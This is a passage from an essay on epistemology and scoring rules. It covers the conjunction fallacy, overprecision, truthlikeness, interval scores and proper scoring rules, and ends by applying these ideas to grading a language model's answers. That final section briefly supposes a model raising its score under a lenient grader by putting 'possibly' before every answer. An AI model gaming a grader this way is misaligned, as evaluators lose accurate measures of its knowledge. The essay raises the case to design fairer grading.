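If this is right, people should make the mistake more often when the added claim is more probable. Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment by Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi about a man called Mark, who may be a scientist and has some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets Mark had, the more people judged "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" more probable than "Mark is a scientist". In another study, 56% of people made the mistake with two unrelated claims, one about a state income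 tax and the other about an actress winning an Academy Award. The mistake becomes less common when researchers ask how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Dorst and Mandelkern expect this too, because any exact number is a complete answer to such a question, so neither description makes the answer more informative.

The other theories offer related explanations. Linnemann and Azhar suggest that people have only rough credences, so they may treat "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" as about equally probable and choose the more specific one. Quillien and colleagues suppose that Linda has a 0.6 chance of being a feminist and an independent 0.05 chance of being a bank teller. They calculate that "feminist bank teller" is then a less misleading summary of those credences, at a distance of 0.72 from them, compared with 0.89 for "bank teller". All these explanations predict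 the basic result, so we can't use the Linda case to determine which is correct.

None of them makes the longer description more probable. Tversky and Kahneman had considered whether people were balancing probability against information, but thought it unlikely that anyone would understand a question about probability that way. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that people often use words like "likely" when they want someone's best guess. They mention that when Kahneman told a class it had broken a rule of logic, a student called out, "You just asked for my opinion!" On this view, some people make no mistake, because they are giving their best guess rather than judging which description is more probable.

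That defence doesn't work for bets. If Linda has a 0.10 chance of being a bank teller and a 0.08 chance of being a feminist bank teller, a ticket that pays $10 if she fits the description is worth $1.00 for "bank teller" and $0.80 for "feminist bank teller". The bet pays nothing extra for a more informative description, yet some people still prefer to bet on the longer one. Quillien and colleagues call this a potentially costly mistake, which people make when they apply a useful way of answering questions to a situation it doesn't suit.

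### Intervals that are too narrow

People make a similar mistake when researchers ask them for a range that is 95% likely to contain the right answer. Their ranges usually contain it only about half the time, a result known as overprecision. In three studies that Yaniv and Foster published in 1997, the ranges contained the truth between 43% and 46% of the time, even though one study asked for 95% ranges and the other two set no target.

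In a blog post, Dorst and Mandelkern argue that psychologists' usual conclusion that people are overconfident is hasty, because people who answer under uncertainty want their answers to be informative as well as true. An estimate that the UN has between 10 and 1,000 members is very likely to be right, but it is barely informative.

Quillien and colleagues quantify this explanation. Their participants' choices between interval estimates fit a model in which the listener imagines a normal distribution centred on the interval, with a standard deviation 0.74 times the interval's width. The interval then extends about 0.67 standard deviations either side of the centre, so it contains about half of the distribution. Speakers who want listeners to infer the right amount of uncertainty should therefore give intervals with about a 50% chance of containing the truth, which is close to what people do.

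This explanation assumes that speakers judge their own uncertainty accurately. If they are also overconfident, their ranges will be narrow for both reasons, and the hit rate alone can't distinguish the two causes. Even if the explanation is right, a person who gives a 50% range when asked for a 95% range has made an error. With a normal distribution, the 95% range is about 2.9 times as wide. An engineer who treats the narrow range as a 95% range will expect the true value to fall outside it one time in twenty, but it will do so about half the time.

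## Whether some false answers are better than others

People who judged "165 to 185" a better estimate of the number of UN countries than "40 to 300" preferred a false answer to a true one. Any theory of how much risk of error to accept for information has to assign some value to false answers, and the theories disagree on what value.

Suppose the delegates in the treaty example actually signed in Geneva. "Paris" is then a precise false answer, and "Paris or Vienna" is a less specific one. The table gives the values of these two answers and of the true but empty answer, with content measured as the share of cities excluded. The values for Levi are calculated with α = 0.8, and those for Hintikka and Pietarinen on the assumption that the four cities were equally probable before the evidence.

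| Theory | Paris | Paris or Vienna | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Hintikka and Pietarinen | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Levi | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Dorst and Mandelkern | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hempel's measure makes a more specific false answer worse than a less specific one, because the loss from a false answer equals its content. Someone choosing between two answers that are equally likely to be true, and both probably false, should therefore give the less specific one.

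Levi's utility ranks the more precise of two false answers higher, because a detail adds the same utility whether or not it is true. Dropping Vienna from "Paris or Vienna" gains 0.05 for certain and loses 0.80 if the delegates signed in Vienna, so it raises expected utility when the credence in Vienna is below 0.0625. This encourages people to be specific when they are unlikely to be right either way. Hintikka and Pietarinen's rule also favours the more precise false answer, because the loss is the content of the answer's denial, and "not Paris" has little content.

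Dorst and Mandelkern give every false guess a score of 0, however detailed it is. If silence also scores 0, a wild guess can do no worse than silence. In the treaty example with J = 5, "Berlin" has an expected value of 0.17, although its credence is only 0.05. Dorst and Mandelkern's guesser would still not choose "Berlin", because the empty answer is worth 1. But students can only gain by guessing on an exam that gives no marks for a blank and deducts none for an error.

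In all four theories, a false answer's score depends only on its content. *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. The answers "1858" and "1066" each exclude every year but one, so they get the same score if the years are weighted equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives a similar example about the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. "Nine" and "nine billion" are both wrong, but "nine" is much closer to the truth.

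### Popper's definition and why it fails

Popper thought that scientific theories are very likely to be false, but also that science makes progress. To hold both views, he needed to explain how one false theory could be closer to the truth than another. Around 1960 he proposed a definition of this closeness, which he called verisimilitude.

He divided the logical consequences of a theory into its truth content, which contains the true ones, and its falsity content, which contains the false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

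- A's truth content includes all of B's, and B's falsity content includes all of A's, and
- at least one of these contents differs between the two theories.

To be closer to the truth, A must have more true consequences without any new false ones, or fewer false consequences without losing any true ones. The definition works well for true theories. They have no false consequences, so of two true theories, the one that implies more is closer to the truth.

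In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give a short proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Let A and B be false theories, and let f be a false consequence of A.

Suppose A has a true consequence t that B lacks, and let f be a false consequence of A. Then "t and f" is false and follows from A. It doesn't follow from B, because t doesn't. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks.

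Now suppose B has a false consequence g that A lacks. "If f, then g" follows from g, so it follows from B. It is true, because in logic a conditional with a false first part counts as true. It can't follow from A, because A entails f and would then entail g as well. So B also has a true consequence that A lacks.

A false answer therefore can't gain a true consequence without gaining a false one, or lose a false consequence without losing a true one. In the treaty example, if the delegates signed in Geneva, "Paris" has four true consequences and four false ones, including "Paris" itself. "Paris or Vienna" has two of each. The numbers always match because adding "or Geneva" turns each false consequence into a true one.

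Hempel had proved a slightly more limited version in 1970 but didn't publish it, according to a note in Oddie (1986), *Popper on Truthlikeness*. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls Popper's reaction disappointing, because he replied only that a precise definition wasn't necessary.

Comparing only the true consequences of theories, a repair that tempted Popper, would bring a false theory closer to the truth whenever we added a claim it didn't already entail. For example, "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Adding such a claim similarly improves a refuted theory's score under Hintikka and Pietarinen's rule.

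### Counting the mistakes

Tichý proposed measuring how similar the possibilities are to one another, an idea that Risto Hilpinen developed independently. Tichý's example is a forecast of whether the weather will be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. Suppose the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" gets one of the three features wrong, so its distance from the truth is 1, while "cold, dry and still" gets all three wrong and has a distance of 3.

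An unspecific forecast leaves several possibilities open, so we need a way to combine their distances from the truth. Tichý and Graham Oddie took the average. Ilkka Niiniluoto instead took the distance of the closest possibility, added the sum of all the distances, and divided by two. The sum is larger for forecasts that leave more possibilities open, so his measure penalizes unspecific ones.

| Forecast | True? | Average distance | Niiniluoto's measure |
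|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hot | Yes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Any weather at all | Yes | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Cold | No | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Cold and dry | No | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 3.0 | 3.0 |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but the distances it uses give 1.0 and 2.0.)

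On the average measure, being more precise can make a false forecast better or worse. Adding "rainy and windy" to "cold" brings it closer to the truth, while adding "dry and still" moves it further away. A false forecast can also be closer to the truth than a true one, as "cold, rainy and windy" is compared with "any weather at all".

Both measures have awkward results. Niiniluoto's measure places "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry", although "still" is just another mistake. The average can place a stronger truth further away than a weaker one. If there are eight planets, "eight or twenty" has an average distance of 6, while "eight, nine or twenty" has one of 4.33. Popper would have rejected this result, but a defender of averaging can reply that the weaker answer adds a possibility that is nearly right. Oddie (2013) proved in *The content, consequence and likeness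 approaches to verisimilitude* that combining a strong version of the likeness approach with Popper's requirements about content brings back the defect in Popper's own definition.

We usually don't know the truth when we answer, but we can calculate an answer's expected distance from it by weighting each possible distance by our credence, as Niiniluoto suggested. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in each of hot, rainy and windy, independently of the others. "Hot, rainy and windy" has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216 and an expected distance of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. On the average measure, "hot" has an expected distance of 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.4, because leaving out a feature counts as half a mistake. Saying nothing has a distance of 1.5. The full forecast therefore has the lowest expected distance, although it is probably false.

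The same is true whatever the person's credences are. An unspecific answer's expected average distance from the truth is the mean of the expected distances of the complete answers it leaves open, so at least one of those answers does at least as well. On Niiniluoto's measure, too, an unspecific answer is never better than every complete one. These measures may show which of two falsehoods is closer to the truth, but they give a person no reason to answer less specifically when unsure.

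### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Miller objected that the number of mistakes depends on the words we use to describe the weather. Let "Minnesotan" mean hot if and only if rainy, and let "Arizonan" mean hot if and only if windy. We can describe every kind of weather by saying whether it is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan. The true description is now "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan", and the ranking of the false forecasts reverses.

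| Forecast in the usual terms | Mistakes | The same forecast in Miller's terms | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan | 1 |

Someone who started with Miller's terms could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan," just as we can define his terms by combining ours. Logic alone therefore doesn't determine which terms are basic, so it doesn't help to object that his are artificial combinations of ours.

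One reply is that some features are more natural than others, and that science can help us find out which. "Hot" and "rainy" might play a causal role that "Minnesotan" doesn't. But until we know which features are natural, we don't know how to estimate an answer's distance from the truth.

Tichý himself replied that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. On his view, a possibility's identity depends partly on which others are next to it, and changing the terms changes which ones those are. This avoids the contradiction, but it has a consequence that is hard to accept, which is that two groups of forecasters could face the same weather with the same evidence, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it.

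A more modest reply may be enough for somebody answering a question. A person who asks for a forecast usually wants to know about heat, rain and wind, and can say so. Closeness to the truth then depends on the question, as informativeness does. This gives the questioner a usable way to compare wrong answers, but it won't satisfy a philosopher who wants to show that physics is getting closer to the truth regardless of what anyone asks.

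### Scoring a numerical range

Numerical questions usually come with a scale on which to measure a miss. Suppose we ask for a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth. Statisticians write the chance of a miss as α (unrelated to Levi's α), so here α is 0.1. The interval score for a range from a to b, which Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, trace to the statistician Robert Winkler in 1972, is

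(b − a) + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth falls outside the range.

Lower scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that some writers reverse the sign, including Gneiting and Raftery in an influential 2007 paper.

The UN has 193 members, so "165 to 185" misses by 8 and "40 to 300" contains the true value. If we ask for a 90% range (α = 0.1), each unit of a miss adds a penalty of 20. The narrow range scores 20 + 20 × 8 = 180 and the wide one scores 260, so the narrow range is better even though it misses. If we ask for a 95% range, the penalty per unit rises to 40, the narrow range scores 340, and the wide one is better. The confidence level we ask for determines how heavily error counts relative to width, so we don't need to choose a separate value like Levi's q or Dorst and Mandelkern's J.

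A person who wants the lowest expected score should report their honest range. Raising the upper end of a 90% range by a tiny amount adds that amount to the score, because the range is wider, but lowers the score by 20 times as much if the truth lies above the range. Raising it is worthwhile as long as the chance that the truth lies above the range is more than 5%, so they should stop when that chance is 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side. Statisticians call this the central 90% interval.

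When the possible values are whole numbers, several ranges can have the same expected score. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For an 80% range, "1 to 2" has a width of 1 and an expected penalty of 2, while "0 to 3" has a width of 3 and no penalty. Both have an expected score of 3, so the score gives the person no reason to choose the shorter range.

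Suppose instead that the score is the width plus a fixed penalty of 10 if the range misses, however large the miss is. Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008) explain in *Trading Bias for Precision* that the best report contains every value whose probability density is above one divided by the penalty, here 0.1. The density is the probability per unit of the scale, and it falls as a person becomes less certain. For someone whose credences follow a normal distribution, the best ranges are as follows.

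| Standard deviation | Width of the best range | Chance that it contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, no value has a density above 0.1. A range that reflected the person's uncertainty would be so wide that the penalty for its width would exceed the penalty for a miss, so the person does best to give no range. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, studied paradoxical behaviour of this kind and proposed a different loss function to avoid it. Rice and colleagues also find it implausible that scientists would treat all misses as equally bad, since getting closer to the true value usually helps. They contrast this with decisions such as whether to license a drug, where only the yes or no matters.

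The interval score still depends on the scale. Raising the lower end of a range from 10 to 100, when the upper end is 10,000, shortens it by less than 1% on a linear scale but by a third on a logarithmic one. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* therefore recommends logarithms when the lower end matters. The honest central interval is the best report on either scale, because changing the scale leaves 5% of the probability beyond each end. But it can reverse the ranking of two wrong answers, much as Miller's change of vocabulary did. If a village has 1,000 inhabitants, "100" is closer than "2,500" on a linear scale, because it is off by 900 instead of 1,500. On a logarithmic scale, "2,500" is closer, because it is off by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10.

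## Reporting probabilities instead of choosing an answer

A person who gives a range still has to decide what to leave out of it. They could avoid that decision by reporting a credence for every possible answer and letting others use those credences as they like. If inquirers need to do no more than this, nobody has to decide how much risk of error to accept for a more informative answer.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. He was replying to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who had argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgments, because they accept hypotheses that evidence never completely proves, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we might accept that a batch of ball bearings for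 roller skates is sound on evidence too weak for us to accept that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus.

Jeffrey replied that how bad a mistake would be depends on how the hypothesis is used. The vaccine could be for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose tests give a probability of 0.99 that it is free of active virus. If a veterinarian counts a safe inoculation as a gain of 1 and an infection as a loss of 20, inoculating a monkey is worthwhile when the probability is above 20/21, or about 0.95. If a physician counts the infection of a child as a loss of 10,000, the probability has to be above 0.9999. The veterinarian should therefore use the vaccine and the physician should not, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for everyone gives one of them bad advice. Reporting 0.99 lets both of them choose correctly. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which bear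 on so many decisions that no single figure could represent how bad a mistake would be.

### Difficulties that Jeffrey and Hempel saw

Jeffrey admitted that his proposal faced great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes each hypothesis, and scientists would find such a theory hard to apply. The proposal is also very unlike ordinary science, where books on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

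Rudner had anticipated the proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious. We could defend him by saying that a report of 0.8 expresses a degree of confidence, much as offering odds of 4 to 1 does, and doesn't require a further belief about that confidence. This defence works better for personal credences than for probabilities that everyone with the same evidence should share.

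Hempel added that scientists calculate probabilities from evidence, so they must at least accept their evidence reports. Jeffrey later devised a rule for revising credences when the evidence is uncertain, which partly answers this objection. Hempel also thought that people must eventually accept some hypotheses as a basis for action. Levi agreed that inquirers need to accept conclusions, but he denied that high probability alone could justify accepting them. But the physician and the veterinarian can both act on a probability of 0.99 without accepting anything about the vaccine.

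### Scoring a set of credences

If inquirers report only credences, we need a way to judge them. Accuracy-first epistemology, which developed from work by the philosopher James Joyce in 1998, holds that only their accuracy matters. Credences are more accurate when they are higher in truths and lower in falsehoods. On this view, any further rule about what to believe has to follow from the aim of accuracy.

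A popular measure is the Brier score, which meteorologists used early on to assess weather forecasts. For each possible answer, we take the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) and square it. Adding up the squares gives a loss, so lower is better. In the treaty example, the credences were 0.50 for Paris, 0.30 for Vienna, 0.15 for Geneva and 0.05 for Berlin. If the delegates signed in Paris, the loss is

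(1 − 0.50)² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365.

The same calculation gives 0.765 for Vienna, 1.065 for Geneva and 1.265 for Berlin. The person doesn't know which city is right, so their expected loss is

0.50 × 0.365 + 0.30 × 0.765 + 0.15 × 1.065 + 0.05 × 1.265 = 0.635.

If they withhold what they know and report 0.25 for each city, the loss is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, whichever city is right. The table compares four reports this person could make.

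| Report | Paris | Vienna | Geneva | Berlin | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest credences | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.635 |
| Only Paris or Vienna, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.750 |
| Certainty about Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

For any report, the expected loss is 0.635 plus the sum of the squared differences between the reported figures and the person's credences. For the flat report, that sum is 0.25² + 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.115. The sum is zero only for the honest report, so every other report has a higher expected loss. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

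The flat report is the closest to the empty answer, and the Brier score penalizes it without a separate term for content. The penalty arises only because this person knows more than the flat report conveys. For someone with no idea which city it was, 0.25 each would be the honest report. Learning more also reduces the expected loss, which is only 0.31 for the person's honest credences after they find the letter apparently written in Berlin.

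This works only if people have to report. Every report except a perfect one has some loss, so silence is the safest choice if it has no loss. We can remove that incentive by scoring silence as a flat report, because honest credences never have a higher expected loss than flat ones.

Under other natural measures of accuracy, people would expect to score better by hiding what they know. If we add up the absolute differences instead of their squares, the honest credences have an expected loss of 1.27, while reporting 0 for all four cities has a loss of 1. Accuracy-first theorists therefore need a reason to allow only strictly proper scores. One argument, due to Oddie and Joyce, is that any set of probabilities could be the only right response to some evidence, such as learning the objective chances. If a score rated other credences at least as highly, a person could switch to them without new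 evidence. This is a good reason to reject such scores, but it relies on a view about evidence as well as the idea of closeness to the truth.

*Guesswork* (Horowitz 2026) avoids choosing a numerical score by treating credences as accurate to the extent that they lead to true guesses when someone must choose between two options, one true and one false. The person's credences lead them to guess "Paris" over "Vienna", which is correct if the delegates signed in Paris. Flat credences permit either guess, which Horowitz ranks below guessing correctly and above guessing wrongly. Withholding knowledge therefore lowers accuracy here too, provided that the knowledge favors the true option.

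### Plain beliefs and trivial truths

Scores for plain beliefs treat empty claims differently. With a reward of R for a true belief and a penalty of W for a false one, the threshold for believing a claim is again W/(R + W). This rule is a version of the Lockean thesis, the view that belief is just sufficiently high credence. A developer can use the same threshold to tell a language model how confident it should be before it answers.

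With R = 1 and W = 2, the threshold is two thirds, and the person in the treaty example should believe five of the fifteen answers.

| Belief | Credence | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paris, Vienna or Geneva | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Paris, Vienna or Berlin | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Paris or Vienna | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Paris, Geneva or Berlin | 0.70 | 0.10 |

As with the date of Darwin's book, the tautology scores highest. The five beliefs together have an expected value of 2.90, while someone who knows nothing about the treaty but believes three tautologies, such as "it either rained or it didn't", scores 3 for certain. But under the Brier score, a credence of 1 in a tautology has a loss of 0, so adding tautologies doesn't change the total.

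Defenders can reply that we should compare people only on a fixed list of propositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an agenda. They also usually define a proposition by the possibilities in which it is true, so all tautologies count as the same proposition and earn R only once. This stops people from earning more R by collecting tautologies, but a longer agenda still contains many weak truths, such as "they signed in Paris or Vienna, or it was raining".

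Another reply is to give important truths more weight. The encyclopedia describes a proposal of this kind by Daniel Rothschild. A belief about fundamental physics might have R = 10 and W = 20, while a belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park might have R = 1 and W = 2. Trivial truths then add little to the total. But both beliefs have the same threshold of two thirds, because importance multiplies R and W equally and so cancels out, as content did under Hempel's measure.

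In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst lets the threshold vary with the proposition and the context. Suppose a false belief always scores −0.5 and a true one scores the share of cities it excludes. The threshold for "Paris" is then 0.5/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.40, so the person should believe it, while the tautology scores 0 because it excludes no cities. This solves the problem of trivial truths, but it requires choosing how much content matters relative to error, and Jeffrey's proposal was meant to avoid that choice.

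A threshold rule can require several beliefs without requiring what follows from them, as with the colour of the liquid. Here it requires three beliefs that together entail "Paris", but not "Paris" itself. Dorst accepts this because the aim of accuracy doesn't create a requirement to believe whatever follows from one's beliefs. He says that requirement is the only reason Hempel and Levi didn't arrive at a threshold rule.

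If R were greater than W, believing both a claim and its denial would be better than suspending judgment, which is absurd. But Steinberger (2018), in *Accuracy and epistemic conservatism*, argues that accuracy alone can't rule this out. Accuracy-first theorists can't simply object that the beliefs contradict each other, since they already permit inconsistent beliefs about large lotteries. So something other than accuracy has to determine how much worse error is than ignorance.

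### Whether fear of error should change a credence

James thought that people could reasonably differ in how they weigh truth against error. The philosopher Thomas Kelly suggested that this might apply to credences too. Two people with the same evidence about an election might have credences of 0.7 and 0.6 that the Democrat will win, because one cares more about believing truths and the other about avoiding errors.

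Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, argues that two people with the same evidence can't end up at 0.7 and 0.6 just because they use different strictly proper scores. Such scores can differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors, but they all favour the same way of updating on evidence, so the two people must have started with different credences. Horowitz contrasts this with ordering at a diner, where a taste for salt is a good reason to choose fries and a taste for sugar is a good reason to choose ice cream.

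The choice of score does matter when people can't have the credences they think best. In a case that Horowitz takes from Sarah Moss, an evil scientist will change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8, and you choose which. The table gives the expected loss that each change adds under three strictly proper scores. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors heavily, and the spherical score penalizes them less.

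| Score | Change to 0.6 | Change to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Spherical | 0.013 | 0.010 |

Horowitz replies that neither option is fully rational, so the case shows little about which credences to have in ordinary life. It is more relevant to giving answers, because someone who may say only "Paris" or "Paris or Vienna" also can't convey all their credences and has to decide which kind of misstatement is worse.

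In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) accepts Horowitz's point about scores but argues that attitudes to risk can guide people's choice of first credences. Before people have any evidence, they have no probabilities with which to calculate expected accuracy, so they need a different rule. In an earlier post, *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, he used a rule that gives a weight λ to the best possible outcome and 1 − λ to the worst. With four cities, a cautious person whose λ is 0.25 or less should begin with a credence of 0.25 in each. A bolder person with a λ of 0.4 should give 0.4 to any one city and 0.2 to each of the others.

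Both then update on evidence in the usual way. If they find the letter from Berlin, credence in Berlin rises to 0.97 for the cautious person and to 0.96 for a bolder person who had favoured Paris. Weaker evidence would leave their credences further apart.

Horowitz had already questioned this kind of approach. If starting credences are simply credences, the claim that several sets of them are reasonable is close to what James's defenders need to prove. The approach also requires one decision rule at the start and another afterwards. Pettigrew can explain the change of rule, since expected accuracy isn't available at the start. But the approach also allows a person with no evidence to favour Paris just because they are willing to take risks, which is harder to accept.

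This dispute is about which credences to have. Once someone has them, reporting them exactly gives the best expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule, however much that person fears error.

### How a score reflects future decisions

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to give a practical account of why scores differ. Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a utility of −1 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home has a utility of −4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5. The veterinarian and the physician also had cutoffs of this kind, at about 0.95 and 0.9999.

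Let q be the cutoff for a decision. After rescaling the stakes, Alice loses 1 − q if it rains and her credence was too low for her to prepare, and q if it stays dry and she prepared for nothing. If she doesn't yet know which decision she will face, she can add up these losses over all the possible cutoffs, giving more weight to decisions that are likelier or have higher stakes. Suppose every cutoff has the same weight, 2. For a credence of x, her expected loss is

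∫ 2(1 − q) dq from x to 1 = (1 − x)² if it rains, and

∫ 2q dq from 0 to x = x² if it doesn't.

These are the squared differences in the Brier score. Putting more weight on cutoffs near 0 and 1 gives the logarithmic score, and putting more weight near 0.5 gives the spherical score. The difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 risk of a house fire matters a great deal to someone buying insurance, so a score like the logarithmic one may be suitable. For rain, most decisions depend on whether it is more likely than not.

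The theorem also implies that how exact a report needs to be depends on the decisions it will be used for. If the umbrella were Alice's only decision, credences of 0.5 and 0.9 would get the same score, and "more than 0.4" would be as useful to her as an exact figure. A score is strictly proper only if practically every cutoff has some weight. This supports Jeffrey's advice to scientists, who can't predict what other people will use their results for.

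The choice of score can also affect which evidence is better to gather. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team won. She can either find out who pitched, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or consult a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise provides no information. Under the Brier score, finding out who pitched is better, with an expected loss of 0.1875 compared with 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, consulting the source is slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.55 compared with 0.56. Horowitz suggests that James's two commands may belong in decisions about gathering evidence.

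### What a list of probabilities leaves open

We can't use a score to decide which question to ask. Levinstein gives more weight to whether it will rain than to whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, because people are more likely to act on the former. He leaves open how finely to divide the possibilities. In the treaty example, suppose we again split Paris into the Left Bank and the Right Bank, with a credence of 0.25 in each. The honest report now has an expected loss of 0.76, and the flat report has 0.80. The penalty for withholding knowledge has fallen from 0.115 to 0.04, although the person knows no less about the city.

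Scoring also requires numbers, and people usually answer in words. "Paris or Vienna" could mean 0.50 for each, with an expected loss of 0.70, or 0.625 and 0.375, which keeps the cities' original proportions and has an expected loss of 0.68. Readers will disagree even more about which numbers "probably Paris, though there is a case for Vienna" means. And if the question is why the delegates signed, someone has to list the possible reasons before anyone can assign probabilities to them.

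Long lists of probabilities can also be useless to the people who receive them. Four figures for the treaty are easy to read, but a full report on the day *On the Origin of Species* came out would need a probability for each of the more than 36,000 days in the nineteenth century. A helpful speaker would decide which details are worth including and how much precision the listener can use, and say something like "probably 1859, and almost certainly the 1850s".

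## Scoring a language model's answers when the truth is known

Language models, too, usually answer in sentences rather than lists of probabilities. A developer who knows the right answer to a question can use the theories of Hempel, Levi and their successors to score those sentences in four steps.

1. List the question's possibilities before reading any answers.
2. Work out which possibilities the answer leaves open.
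3. Mark the answer true if the right possibility is among them, and false if it isn't.
4. Give the answer a payoff that depends on whether it is true and how many possibilities it leaves open.

Suppose the delegates in the treaty example signed in Paris, and a model replies "in a French-speaking city, after weeks of talks". The reply leaves Paris and Geneva open, so it counts as true and earns the payoff for a true answer with two cities. The remark about the talks excludes no city, so it doesn't affect the score. A reply that leaves none of the four cities open, such as "Rome", counts as false.

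The list has to be set first because the score depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. Splitting Paris into its two banks, for example, changed the score.

### From a sentence to a set of possibilities

"I don't know" rules out no cities, so the developer can score it as the empty answer. If it scored lower, the model could do better by saying "Paris, Vienna, Geneva or Berlin", which tells the questioner no more about where the delegates signed. Dorst and Mandelkern say that a related reply, "I don't want to guess", feels like opting out of the question. A developer still has to give such replies, and silence, a score.

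"Possibly Paris" also rules out nothing if we take it literally, although most listeners would infer that the speaker favours Paris. The developer can score it as the empty answer or as "Paris", but must choose before looking at the truth. Suppose a lenient grader gives it 1 point if the delegates signed in Paris, and otherwise 0.25, the score for an empty answer. If the model's credence in Paris is 0.50, "possibly Paris" has an expected score of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.625, compared with 0.50 for plain "Paris". A model could then raise its expected score by putting "possibly" in front of every answer. Popper complained that astrologers did something similar by making their predictions too vague to be refuted.

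"It depends" on its own is also empty, because the treaty question has one right answer. "It depends which treaty you mean" is not empty, because it points out a possible fault in the question. If the question is ambiguous, the developer should rewrite it or leave it out of the test. The developer can give full credit to "Vienna if you mean the draft, Paris if you mean the final text" only if the question asks about both documents.

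A fair rule is to credit a vague answer only for the possibilities that every reasonable reading rules out. "Somewhere near the Alps" fits Geneva on every reading, Vienna on some, and Paris and Berlin on none, so it gets the same score as "Geneva or Vienna". For the date of Darwin's book, three graders might read "around the middle of the century" as 1845 to 1855, 1840 to 1860 and 1835 to 1865. All three ranges exclude the 69 years of the century outside the widest one, so the answer gets the same score as "between 1835 and 1865".

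Under this rule, a model can't raise its score by giving a vague answer instead of listing the possibilities that answer might include. But the rule ignores some of the information in a vague answer, since a reader who hears "near the Alps" will probably favour Geneva over Vienna.

Graders still have to decide which readings are reasonable, how much a reader can work out from background knowledge, and what to do with incomplete answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, uses a language model to sort replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. This model was chosen because it agreed with human graders better than the other models tried. Its instructions describe a partial answer as accurate and nearly complete but lacking detail. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether "in the 1850s" is a nearly complete date for Darwin's book.

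Researchers can also turn the same four grades into very different scores. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) counts partial answers as correct and leaves out questions the model didn't attempt. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model gets 40 right, 20 partly right and 20 wrong, and doesn't attempt 20. Its score by this method is 60/80, or 75%. If we count only the fully correct answers and divide by all 100 questions, its score is 40%.

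A developer can avoid some of these judgments by asking the model to end with a list of the possibilities it hasn't ruled out. The grader then scores only the list, so hedging in the explanation doesn't affect the score.

### Discounted accuracy, u65 and u80

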